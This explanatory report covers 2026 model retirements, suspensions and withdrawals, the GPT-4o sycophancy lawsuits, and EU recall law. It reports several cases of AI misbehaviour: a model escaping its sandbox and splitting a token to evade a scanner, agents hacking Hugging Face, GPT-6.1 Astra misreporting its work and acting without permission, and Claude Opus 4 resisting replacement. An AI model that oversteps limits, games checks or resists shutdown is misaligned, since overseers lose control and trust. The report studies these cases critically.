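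GPT-4o's admirers objected again. ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026) describes a loyal following who preferred the model's tone, some of whom argued for it online. OpenAI had written that losing the model would be frustrating for some users, and this time it did not bring GPT-4o back.

OpenAI was in a stronger position than in August. It had announced the retirement date in advance and added settings to ChatGPT that let users choose a friendlier style or adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. These settings were an attempt to offer what people liked about GPT-4o without keeping the model. OpenAI wrote that most usage had shifted to GPT-5.2, but this doesn't show that the settings satisfied the people who had stayed with GPT-4o.

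### What the lawsuits allege

The lawsuits over GPT-4o describe several kinds of harm, and by late October 2026 apparently no court had decided whether the model caused any of them.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had validated the suicidal thoughts of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died that April (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*, 2026). The same month, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate and his mother's are both suing, and his alleges that the chatbot encouraged his delusion that she was spying on him (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, 2026).

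Sam Nelson died of an accidental overdose at 19. His parents allege that ChatGPT refused to advise him about drugs until OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, and that it later suggested the combination that killed him, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026). Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of conversation with ChatGPT made them psychotic. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group, say that both are recovering.

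Many of the plaintiffs argue that these harms share a cause, ChatGPT's "sycophantic design" (National Law Review, *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived*, 2026). Some also blame a rushed launch. In complaints from November 2025, plaintiffs allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests for GPT-4o into one week so that it could launch the model a day before a Google event (International Business Times UK, *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, 2026).

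Conversation records can show what ChatGPT wrote, but not what would have happened if it had answered differently. Nelson's case may offer unusually good evidence about whether GPT-4o changed the advice he received. The records would support that claim if they confirm that ChatGPT refused his questions before GPT-4o and answered similar ones afterwards. A court would still have to decide whether the advice caused his death.

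Most of these deaths happened before OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, so they are not evidence about that decision. Adam Raine, Nelson and Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old whose mother is also suing, all died before GPT-5 launched. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, died on 12 February 2026, the day before GPT-4o left ChatGPT. Her parents allege that the model advised her to reduce and then stop her epilepsy medication, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). If they are right, the August reversal may have contributed to her death, though another model might have given her the same advice.

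### OpenAI's answers and the state of the cases

OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death and argues that his "misuse" or "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm. By contrast, a spokesperson called Nelson's death heartbreaking and said he had used a version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. OpenAI made a similar comment about Wan and said its newer models were better at recognizing urgent situations.

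Those comments are relevant to the risk for people who use ChatGPT now, but they don't answer a claim about someone who used it before.

OpenAI's main legal argument is that ChatGPT is a "software based service" and not a product. American product liability law, which lets people sue over a defective design, traditionally covers only products. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar argument in October 2026 in a Florida court, where it faces suits over a mass shooting. But in a case against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, a court had already treated a chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific features of its design.

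The plaintiffs mostly want money. Carrier's mother is seeking punitive damages, which a court awards to punish a defendant, on top of any compensation. Nelson's parents also want the court to make OpenAI pause ChatGPT Health, a newer service that lets people upload their medical records. They have little reason to ask for GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT, since OpenAI has already removed it.

Many of the cases are now before one judge in San Francisco. Lawyers proposed this in November 2025 for eight cases, five of them over deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In February 2026, the court agreed to coordinate twelve. It found that they raised common questions of law and fact, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. That finding is about handling the cases efficiently and does not decide who is right. The group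 had at least 18 cases by June, and Tech Justice Law expects the suits it filed in October to join them.

In another procedural ruling, in April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg let a suit by Soelberg's family continue over OpenAI's objection that the family was suing in federal and state court at once. He reasoned that whether the chatbot contributed to Adams's death is a different question from whether it contributed to her son's.

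State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida was the first, in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas sued later that month (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. They cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that the company manipulates users to keep them talking. Because these suits cover ChatGPT as a whole, they could matter to OpenAI long after interest in GPT-4o has faded.

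### Safety, cost or low use

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said its newer models had the improvements GPT-4o's users had asked for, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It added that retiring old models let it concentrate on the ones most people used. It did not mention safety or the lawsuits, and it gave no cost figures.

Good evidence supports low use as a reason for the retirement. Altman had said in August that usage would decide how long GPT-4o stayed, and OpenAI retired several other old models on the same day. It gave much the same reason for retiring o3 and GPT-4.5 in May.

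But the 0.1 percent figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, because the total includes free users, who could not. If one user in twenty paid, which is only an assumption, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of paying users. About 800,000 people were still choosing GPT-4o if the figure applied to the 800 million who used ChatGPT each week in autumn 2025.

A developer has to keep servers ready for each model it offers, so a model with few users is expensive to run per user. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that the cost and complexity of keeping its models available rise roughly in proportion to their number. OpenAI probably faces a similar problem, and in May it said that retiring little-used models would help it serve its newest ones better.

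The evidence that safety was a reason for the retirement is circumstantial. GPT-4o had scored nearly three times as high for sycophancy as GPT-5, and people were suing over the model. OpenAI announced the retirement one day before the court hearing on whether to coordinate those lawsuits. A company facing such lawsuits would also have a strong legal reason not to say it was withdrawing a dangerous model.

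OpenAI's other decisions don't fit that explanation well. If it had thought GPT-4o too dangerous to offer, it would have had little reason to bring the model back in August, let some business customers use it until April or leave versions of it in the API. One detail does support the safety explanation. Three days after the retirement, OpenAI also ended access to chatgpt-4o-latest, whose name suggests it was the API version closest to the one in ChatGPT. But OpenAI had given developers about three months' notice, which a company would not normally do if it saw an urgent danger. Low use and cost are enough to explain the retirement. Safety may have made the decision easier, but nothing OpenAI has published shows that it did.

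### Ordinary deprecation

OpenAI often retires models, and most retirements cause far less argument than GPT-4o's. It removed the original GPT-5 from ChatGPT about six months after launch, and GPT-5.1 lasted only from November 2025 to March 2026.

Developers publish retirement schedules so that their business customers can prepare. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists each Claude model in its API as active, legacy, deprecated or retired. Anthropic fully supports active models, while legacy models get no more updates and may be deprecated later. For a deprecated model, Anthropic recommends a replacement and normally sets a retirement date, after which any request to the model fails.

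Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. On 30 September 2026, it told developers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a year old, on 30 November, and it recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead. Anthropic's retirement dates apply only to services it operates. Amazon and Google, which also offer Claude models, set their own.

An owner of an old Pentium could keep using it for as long as it worked, but a business that has built software around Sonnet 4.5 has 61 days to move to another model. The new model may be worse for that business even if it is better in general.

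### How a better model can break a customer's software

Suppose an insurer's software sends each customer letter to a model and asks for the policy number, the date and the type of claim in a fixed format. If a replacement model adds a friendly opening sentence, the software may not be able to read the reply, even though every fact in it is correct. The new model might also refuse some letters about injuries that the old one accepted.

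Some of these failures are obvious at once. Many programs set the temperature, which controls how much a model's replies vary. Newer Claude models reject any request that changes it from the default. An insurer that had set a low temperature on Sonnet 4.5 to get consistent answers would receive error messages after switching to Sonnet 5.5, until someone rewrote the request.

A silent failure can do more damage. Private DevOps' *The change, and the date that matters* (2026), a vendor's blog post, warns that a new model's speed, refusals and formatting can change without producing an error message, and that a business may not notice for weeks. If the insurer processes 50,000 letters a day and the new model miscategorizes 1 percent of them, it would have 500 wrong records after one day and 10,500 after three weeks.

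To avoid this, a customer can keep a set of old letters with the correct answers and run them through both models before switching. Anthropic recommends testing well before the retirement date. But the customer has to do this testing, and repeat it each time a model is retired.

OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that customers whose work depends on an older model can turn on access to certain older models for a limited period. This is a sensible compromise because it costs much less than keeping every model available to everyone, but it only postpones the move to a newer model.

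### Anthropic's commitments on retired models

Even a long notice period ends with the model's removal. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, promises that the company's removals will at least be reversible. Anthropic will keep the weights of every model it has released to the public for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models that it uses heavily inside the company from that date on.

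Anthropic also promised to interview each model when deprecating it and to record any preferences the model expresses about the development and use of future models, but it did not promise to act on those preferences.

Anthropic had four reasons. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable, and researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones. It was also worried about safety, because some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence. It strongly preferred to do so ethically, but sometimes took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other option. The last reason, which Anthropic called the most speculative, was that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

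The first two reasons support keeping a model available, which Anthropic did not promise, more than they support storing its weights. The safety reason better supports the promise to store the weights, because a model that tends to resist permanent shutdown might resist less if the shutdown were less permanent. Anthropic did not report testing this idea when it announced the policy.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Mowshowitz called the promises excellent first steps that went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. He also wrote that much remained to be done, especially finding a practical way to keep some access to old models.

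Anthropic had already tried the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's replies about its retirement were mostly neutral but included requests to standardize the interviews and give more help to users attached to a retiring model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page for those users.

Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026), paying subscribers can still use the model, and developers can apply for access. Anthropic chose to keep it available because many users and researchers were fond of its character. When interviewers asked about its preferences, Opus 3 expressed an interest in sharing its own writing, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter for weekly essays, to run for at least three months. Staff review the essays before posting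 them but do not edit them.

The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* (2026) is sceptical, as its title shows. Anthropic concedes that the interview setting can bias a model's replies, so a request for a newsletter is weak evidence that the model wants anything. But the newsletter costs little, so Anthropic loses little if the request reflected no real preference. Continued access costs more but has a clearer benefit, because people who valued Opus 3 can keep using it.

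Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models. It retired six more between February and August 2026, and in October it still wrote in its schedule that it hoped to offer public access to past models "at some point". Its decision about Opus 3 was also easier than OpenAI's about GPT-4o. Anthropic considered Opus 3 its best-aligned model when it released the model, so it could please the model's admirers without restoring behaviour it had been trying to remove.

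## Models suspended, restricted or held back in 2026

Between June and September 2026, safety or national security was the stated reason for four decisions to keep a model from some or all of its users. By contrast, OpenAI did not mention safety when it retired GPT-4o.

| Model | What prompted the decision | Who decided | What happened | What ended it, or could |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | A way around the model's safeguards | The US government | Nobody could use it from 12 June to 1 July | A new filter and promises to the government |
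| OpenAI's long-horizon model | It broke through restrictions while working | OpenAI | Staff lost access, then regained some of it | New tests, more training and a monitor |
| GPT-6 Astra | Its skill at cyberattacks | OpenAI | OpenAI released it with its strongest cyber functions restricted | Approval, for people who defend computer systems |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and acting without permission | OpenAI | OpenAI cancelled the October release | A later model that met OpenAI's standard |

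### Dangerous capabilities and defective behaviour

A dangerous capability is a model's ability to do something harmful when asked, such as GPT-6 Astra's skill at cyberattacks. The model does what its user wants, so the danger depends on who the user is. A defect in behaviour is something the model does that its user did not ask for, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's false reports about its own work.

Restricting access affects these two problems differently, as a pair of simple formulas shows.

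> Harm from misuse = users × share who are malicious × share of those who get past the safeguards × harm each one does
>
> Harm from misbehaviour = tasks × chance that the model oversteps in a task × harm each time

Suppose that 10 million people use a model and 100 of them would use it for an attack. If the developer limits the model to 100,000 professionals whose identity and work it has checked, it may keep out all 100 attackers. Suppose also that the model oversteps in one task out of 10,000, and that each person gives it ten tasks a day. The restriction reduces incidents from 10,000 a day to 100, but only because fewer people use the model. The risk per task stays the same, and the damage per incident may rise, because professionals are more likely to connect the model to important systems.

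### The order to suspend Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few trusted organizations that used it to find and fix security flaws. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own employees. The order was an export control and took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

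Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to Amazon researchers' discovery of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Whether this was serious depends on how the safeguards work. Anthropic's filters are classifiers, which are smaller AI systems. Because they make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless as well. This safety margin means that a jailbreak can get past the classifier without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic distinguishes three degrees:

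- A minor jailbreak gets a probably harmless request through.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

Anthropic considered Amazon's discovery minor. It found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, attackers could have done the same things with another model despite the suspension.

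Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. It also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their agreement makes Anthropic's case more believable, though the account of it is Anthropic's own. An official could also have worried more about the next jailbreak than about this one, since outsiders had found a gap by the third day after launch.

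Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow jailbreak. It argued that the same standard would block nearly all new models from the leading developers, because every safeguard in the industry has some gap. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so under a transparent process set out in law.

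*Microprocessor Report* defended chip makers in a similar way in 1995, arguing that a company could not replace its processors for every erratum. The argument applies equally well to jailbreaks, but it doesn't help anyone decide which ones are serious enough to justify suspending or restricting a model.

Anthropic has since proposed a scale for this, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

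1. How much does it add to what an attacker could already do with other tools?
2. How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
3. How little skill and effort does it take to turn into an attack?
4. How easily can someone find out about it?

Amazon's technique would score low on the first two questions, based on Anthropic's account. It might score high on the third, because Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Until the companies agree on how much each question counts, two people could use the same scale and still disagree about whether to withdraw a model.

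### What had changed when Fable 5 returned

The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after the order. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

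Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most powerful models and their safeguards, and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. It also promised to provide staff and computing power for joint research and to work towards a voluntary industry standard. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The negotiations therefore covered much more than one jailbreak. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners, according to DW, the German broadcaster.

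Anthropic's technical change was to train a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Like the patches for Meltdown, the classifier is a field mitigation with a drawback for users. Anthropic warned that it would block more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

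Even an accurate filter can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose people send a million debugging requests a day and 100 of them use the forbidden technique. A classifier that catches 99 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would block 99 attempts and about 10,000 harmless requests.

BridgeMind, a group that tests AI models, claimed that the effect was severe. In its tests, Fable 5's debugging score fell from 86.2 before the suspension to 25.9 afterwards. Its score for refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does, fell from 73.6 to 38.4. BridgeMind blamed requests that went to Opus 4.8 instead. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reported that nobody had independently verified the results. The fall in debugging looks too large to be explained by the switch to Opus 4.8, unless that model does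 very badly on the same test.

Subscribers soon faced another restriction, unrelated to security. Anthropic planned to limit Fable 5 to customers who paid per use, starting on 8 July. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reports that, after complaints, the company let existing subscribers keep the model until 12 July. An Anthropic engineer said the company planned to return Fable to ordinary subscriptions when it had enough computing capacity.

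### A model that kept trying

OpenAI made the second decision, which concerned a model that the public had never used. In the spring of 2026, it gave some employees access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this model often looked for a way around restrictions, whereas earlier models usually stopped when they met one.

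In one test, OpenAI asked the model to compete in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. But the contest's instructions tell participants to submit their results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox, an isolated environment, should have blocked outside access, but the model spent an hour finding a weakness in it so that it could upload its work.

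The conflicting instructions partly explain why the model chose GitHub, but not why it broke out of the sandbox to get there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the model's method, and six later record-breaking entries cite it. The leak did no obvious harm and may have helped the contest. If the model had uploaded something confidential, pausing it afterwards would not have recovered the information.

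In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a code that gives access to a system. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner did not detect it. The model told the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner, and wrote the same in its reasoning.

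OpenAI's controls had missed such behaviour because they checked one action at a time. Splitting a piece of text in two and joining two pieces together are each harmless, so only the sequence of actions shows that the model is getting around a block.

OpenAI paused the model and made four changes:

- It turned the incidents into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, because some of the trouble came from forgetting them.
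- It added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop the work and alert the user.
- It made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

OpenAI then recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and that everything they missed was low severity. One miss was a command that would have shut down every program the model was allowed to stop on the machine it was using. It did no damage because it timed out. The low severity rating seems generous, since the model could not have predicted that the command would fail.

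When OpenAI published its account on 20 July, limited access had been back for several weeks without a serious breach. That is encouraging, but so few users provide little evidence about rare failures, and OpenAI gave no figures for how often the monitor worked. That summer, hundreds of OpenAI's agents also hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. The incident shows that fixing one internal deployment had not made all of OpenAI's agents safe, though it isn't direct evidence against the new monitor because the agents were not in ordinary office use.

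### GPT-6 Astra and its restricted functions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the company's first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the model to businesses at first so they could deal with vulnerabilities.

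This head start resembles the secrecy before Meltdown was disclosed, but that secrecy lasted about seven months. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, promised the model to all paying ChatGPT customers "over the coming days", which left a business little time to find and repair many flaws.

The more lasting restriction was on what people could do with the model. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, while OpenAI planned to offer less restrictive safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. This is a sensible way to handle a dangerous capability, because network owners can use the same skills as attackers to find weaknesses first, and withholding the whole model would also have denied it to people who wanted it for ordinary tasks such as working on a spreadsheet.

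The restriction also hinders honest security researchers without special access, and OpenAI has not relaxed it for newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has stricter cyber safeguards that could limit some legitimate research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra's behaviour had improved as well. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48 percent of the time when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

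That is a large improvement on one test, which covers a type of failure OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI had written in July that no fixed set of tests could anticipate every behaviour.

OpenAI also reported that Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. Such models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a monitor can check those steps for signs of misbehaviour. The long-horizon model had been easy to catch because it wrote in its reasoning that it was evading the scanner. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a 27-page chapter on monitoring, which includes tests of whether the model can control what it writes in its reasoning and whether it can evade a monitor.

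Blocking cyber requests does not address this problem. A model can misreport its work on an accountant's spreadsheet as easily as on a hacker's program, and if its reasoning reveals less, both the accountant and OpenAI are less likely to notice. OpenAI restricted access to a dangerous capability but released a model whose defects, if any, would be harder to detect.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

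OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, says the model wrote better than its predecessors and could complete harder work without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had or had not done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

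The second defect was closely tied to one of the improvements. OpenAI had been trying to reduce "laziness", a model's tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. A model needs persistence to be useful for long work, but one that never stops will eventually push through an obstacle that someone put there for a good reason. Jain described this as a trade-off in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* and said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar".

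The two defects are worse together. A user can often repair the damage from an unauthorized action if the model reports it, but if the model hides it, the user may keep relying on the result and give the model more freedom next time.

Restricting access would have been a poor remedy, because even a bank or hospital that passed every check would have had a model that exceeded its instructions and sometimes misreported what it had done. OpenAI could have released the model with a strict monitor, as it did for its own staff in the summer, but customers would have depended on the monitor to catch problems that the model concealed.

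Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, called this a delay, while Mint wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release. Both descriptions are partly right. OpenAI gave up on releasing that version but hoped to use its base model for later ones, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. Keeping the base model and repeating the later training is more like making a new stepping of a chip than destroying a warehouse of finished chips.

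In May 2025, after rolling back the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch. Its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public sign that it meant this. The announcement came at a convenient time, after weeks of reports about misbehaving agents and one day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump. But it also came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, which was inconvenient because the company had often launched new models there.

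### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, fifty days after the announcement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable model for complex professional work. According to CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades*, OpenAI had strengthened the systems that detect unauthorized actions.

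The new model was no less dangerous if misused. Like GPT-6 Astra, it reached the critical level for cybersecurity. The technology site InfoCity reported in *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) that it was also OpenAI's first public model at the "high" level for speeding up the development of new AI. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 because of its behaviour, so a more capable successor could still meet the standard that GPT-6.1 had failed.

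In the week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models because an agent had got through a gap in its internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. OpenAI treated this as a separate matter from GPT-6.1. According to Beaumont, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident of additional safeguards. By mid-November it had resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access.

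Cutting off a model's internet access works even if nobody understands why the model misbehaves, which makes it a good emergency measure. But it doesn't remove the tendency to misbehave, and customers want agents that can use the internet.

### Stopping before release and withdrawing afterwards

Anthropic's users lost a model they had already begun to use, while OpenAI's users lost only the chance to use one. Fable 5 had been available for three days, so few businesses could have built anything important on it. If the government had suspended it after a year, many companies would have had to rewrite their software without notice. Intel also caught the Cougar Point flaw early, three weeks after the first computers with the chipset went on sale.

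The lost revenue is hard to estimate because customers could use another model from the same company. Fable 5's users still had Opus 4.8, and people waiting for GPT-6.1 Astra still had GPT-6 Astra. The companies probably lost some sales at the expensive end of the market. After Fable 5 became available again, developers paid $10 per million tokens they sent to it and $50 per million it produced. (A token is a piece of text, usually shorter than a word.) OpenAI also delayed the return on its work on GPT-6.1, though reusing the base model would recover part of it.

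Competition usually makes both choices harder. During the Fable 5 suspension, dissatisfied customers could switch to OpenAI. In September, OpenAI risked Anthropic releasing something better while OpenAI waited. But the pressure may have been unusually weak that month, because both companies were publicly calling for slower development. OpenAI does not seem to have lost its position because of the delay. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra, it said the model beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

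Stopping a model early helps a developer most with publicity. Nobody outside OpenAI could have complained about GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour, and the company could have skipped the version without explanation. It chose to announce the flaw, which let it present the decision as a sign of caution. Anthropic, by contrast, had to explain a product's disappearance within hours while apologizing to its customers and arguing with the government.

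Unlike a chip that stays in the factory, a model with internet access can affect outsiders even if it is held back from the public, for example by breaking into another company's computers. Mint reports that many of the known incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that the company never intended to release. The people who ran Hugging Face were not customers and had not agreed to take part in a test.

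### Written rules for models already in use

In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams described what a developer could do if it discovered a serious danger after releasing a model. It could block certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove some of its functions, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. They recommended that developers keep control over access, set up teams to prepare these measures, and warn customers that they might use them. The proposal covered only models that the developer hosts, because these measures are largely unenforceable once people have their own copies.

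Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone within hours, but not for foreign nationals alone. Even a developer that controls access to its model can exclude a group of users only if it already knows who belongs to the group.

The leading developers have written their own policies, which deal mainly with dangerous capabilities. These policies cover what must happen before a release in much more detail than when to withdraw a model afterwards.

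| Policy | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Safeguards for any model at the "high" level; at the "critical" level, safeguards during development too | Review the safeguards if evidence suggests that they are not working |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024 version) | Stronger safeguards for models that reach certain capability thresholds | If a model lacks the safeguards it needs and temporary measures are not enough, withdraw it and substitute a less capable one |
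| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Approval of a written argument that the model is safe enough | Update the argument, and the safeguards if necessary |

Of these, Anthropic's 2024 policy came closest to a rule for withdrawing a model, but the company has since replaced that version. The promises it made when Fable 5 returned are less drastic. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic says it will start putting preliminary mitigations in place as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. A mitigation could be another classifier, so this does not commit Anthropic to taking a model out of service.

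The capability rules fit only one of the four decisions well. GPT-6 Astra reached the cybersecurity level in OpenAI's framework, and OpenAI limited the relevant functions. Fable 5 went offline because of a government order, although Anthropic believed that its safeguards were working. The long-horizon model and GPT-6.1 Astra had defects in behaviour, which the framework's levels do not measure. Those levels cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, according to the contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

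OpenAI tested GPT-6.1 Astra for deception and overstepping, and stopped the model because of the results. But Jain described the standard only as an "extremely high bar", and a standard without a number is easy to lower when a competitor is ahead or a launch is late. If the standard is a published number, a company can train a model to pass that particular test without removing the defect. OpenAI could reduce both risks by publishing a shelved model's scores beside those of its predecessor and successor, and by letting outsiders run tests that the company had not used in training.

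## Orders to withdraw a model, and copies that cannot be taken back

A developer's own policy matters little once a government orders it to remove a model. The US government, for example, used an export control to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to have a model taken off the market. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models for other reasons. None of these authorities can easily remove a copy that someone has already downloaded.

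### Withdrawal and recall in EU law

EU law distinguishes between withdrawing a product and recalling it. Under the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, a withdrawal is meant to keep an AI system that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall applies to a system customers already have, and is meant to return it to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. By these definitions, locking unsold Pentiums in a warehouse was a withdrawal, and exchanging the chips in people's computers was closer to a recall.

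A developer can withdraw a hosted model from new and existing users by switching it off. The developer of an open-weight model can stop offering the file, but recalling it would mean removing copies from other people's computers.

Both definitions refer to an AI *system*, while the Commission's power covers general-purpose AI *models*. A model is the trained component, and a system is a finished product that contains one, such as ChatGPT. Many companies may build systems on the same model. The definitions don't make clear whether recalling a model would require all those companies to switch off their products, so a court might have to decide.

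### How the Commission could order a recall

The Commission can act in three steps:

1. **Ask for information.** Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, it can request documents from the model's provider, the company that puts it on the market.
2. **Evaluate the model.** The European Commission's *Article 92* allows it to appoint independent experts and to request access to the model, including its source code.
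3. **Request measures.** Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can ask the provider to comply with its legal duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests a measure. If the provider of one of the most capable models offers to reduce a systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm across the EU), the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. Anthropic similarly got Fable 5 back by making promises to the US government, but it negotiated after losing the model.

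To request a mitigation, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Read literally, Article 93 sets a vaguer condition for the most drastic measure, a withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". In practice, the Commission would struggle to show that a recall was necessary if it had not evaluated the model, or if a filter would have solved the problem.

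Although the article uses the word "request", a provider that refuses one risks a fine. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum as 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

### No recall by early December 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. By early December, it had not publicly ordered any provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and was still asking for information.

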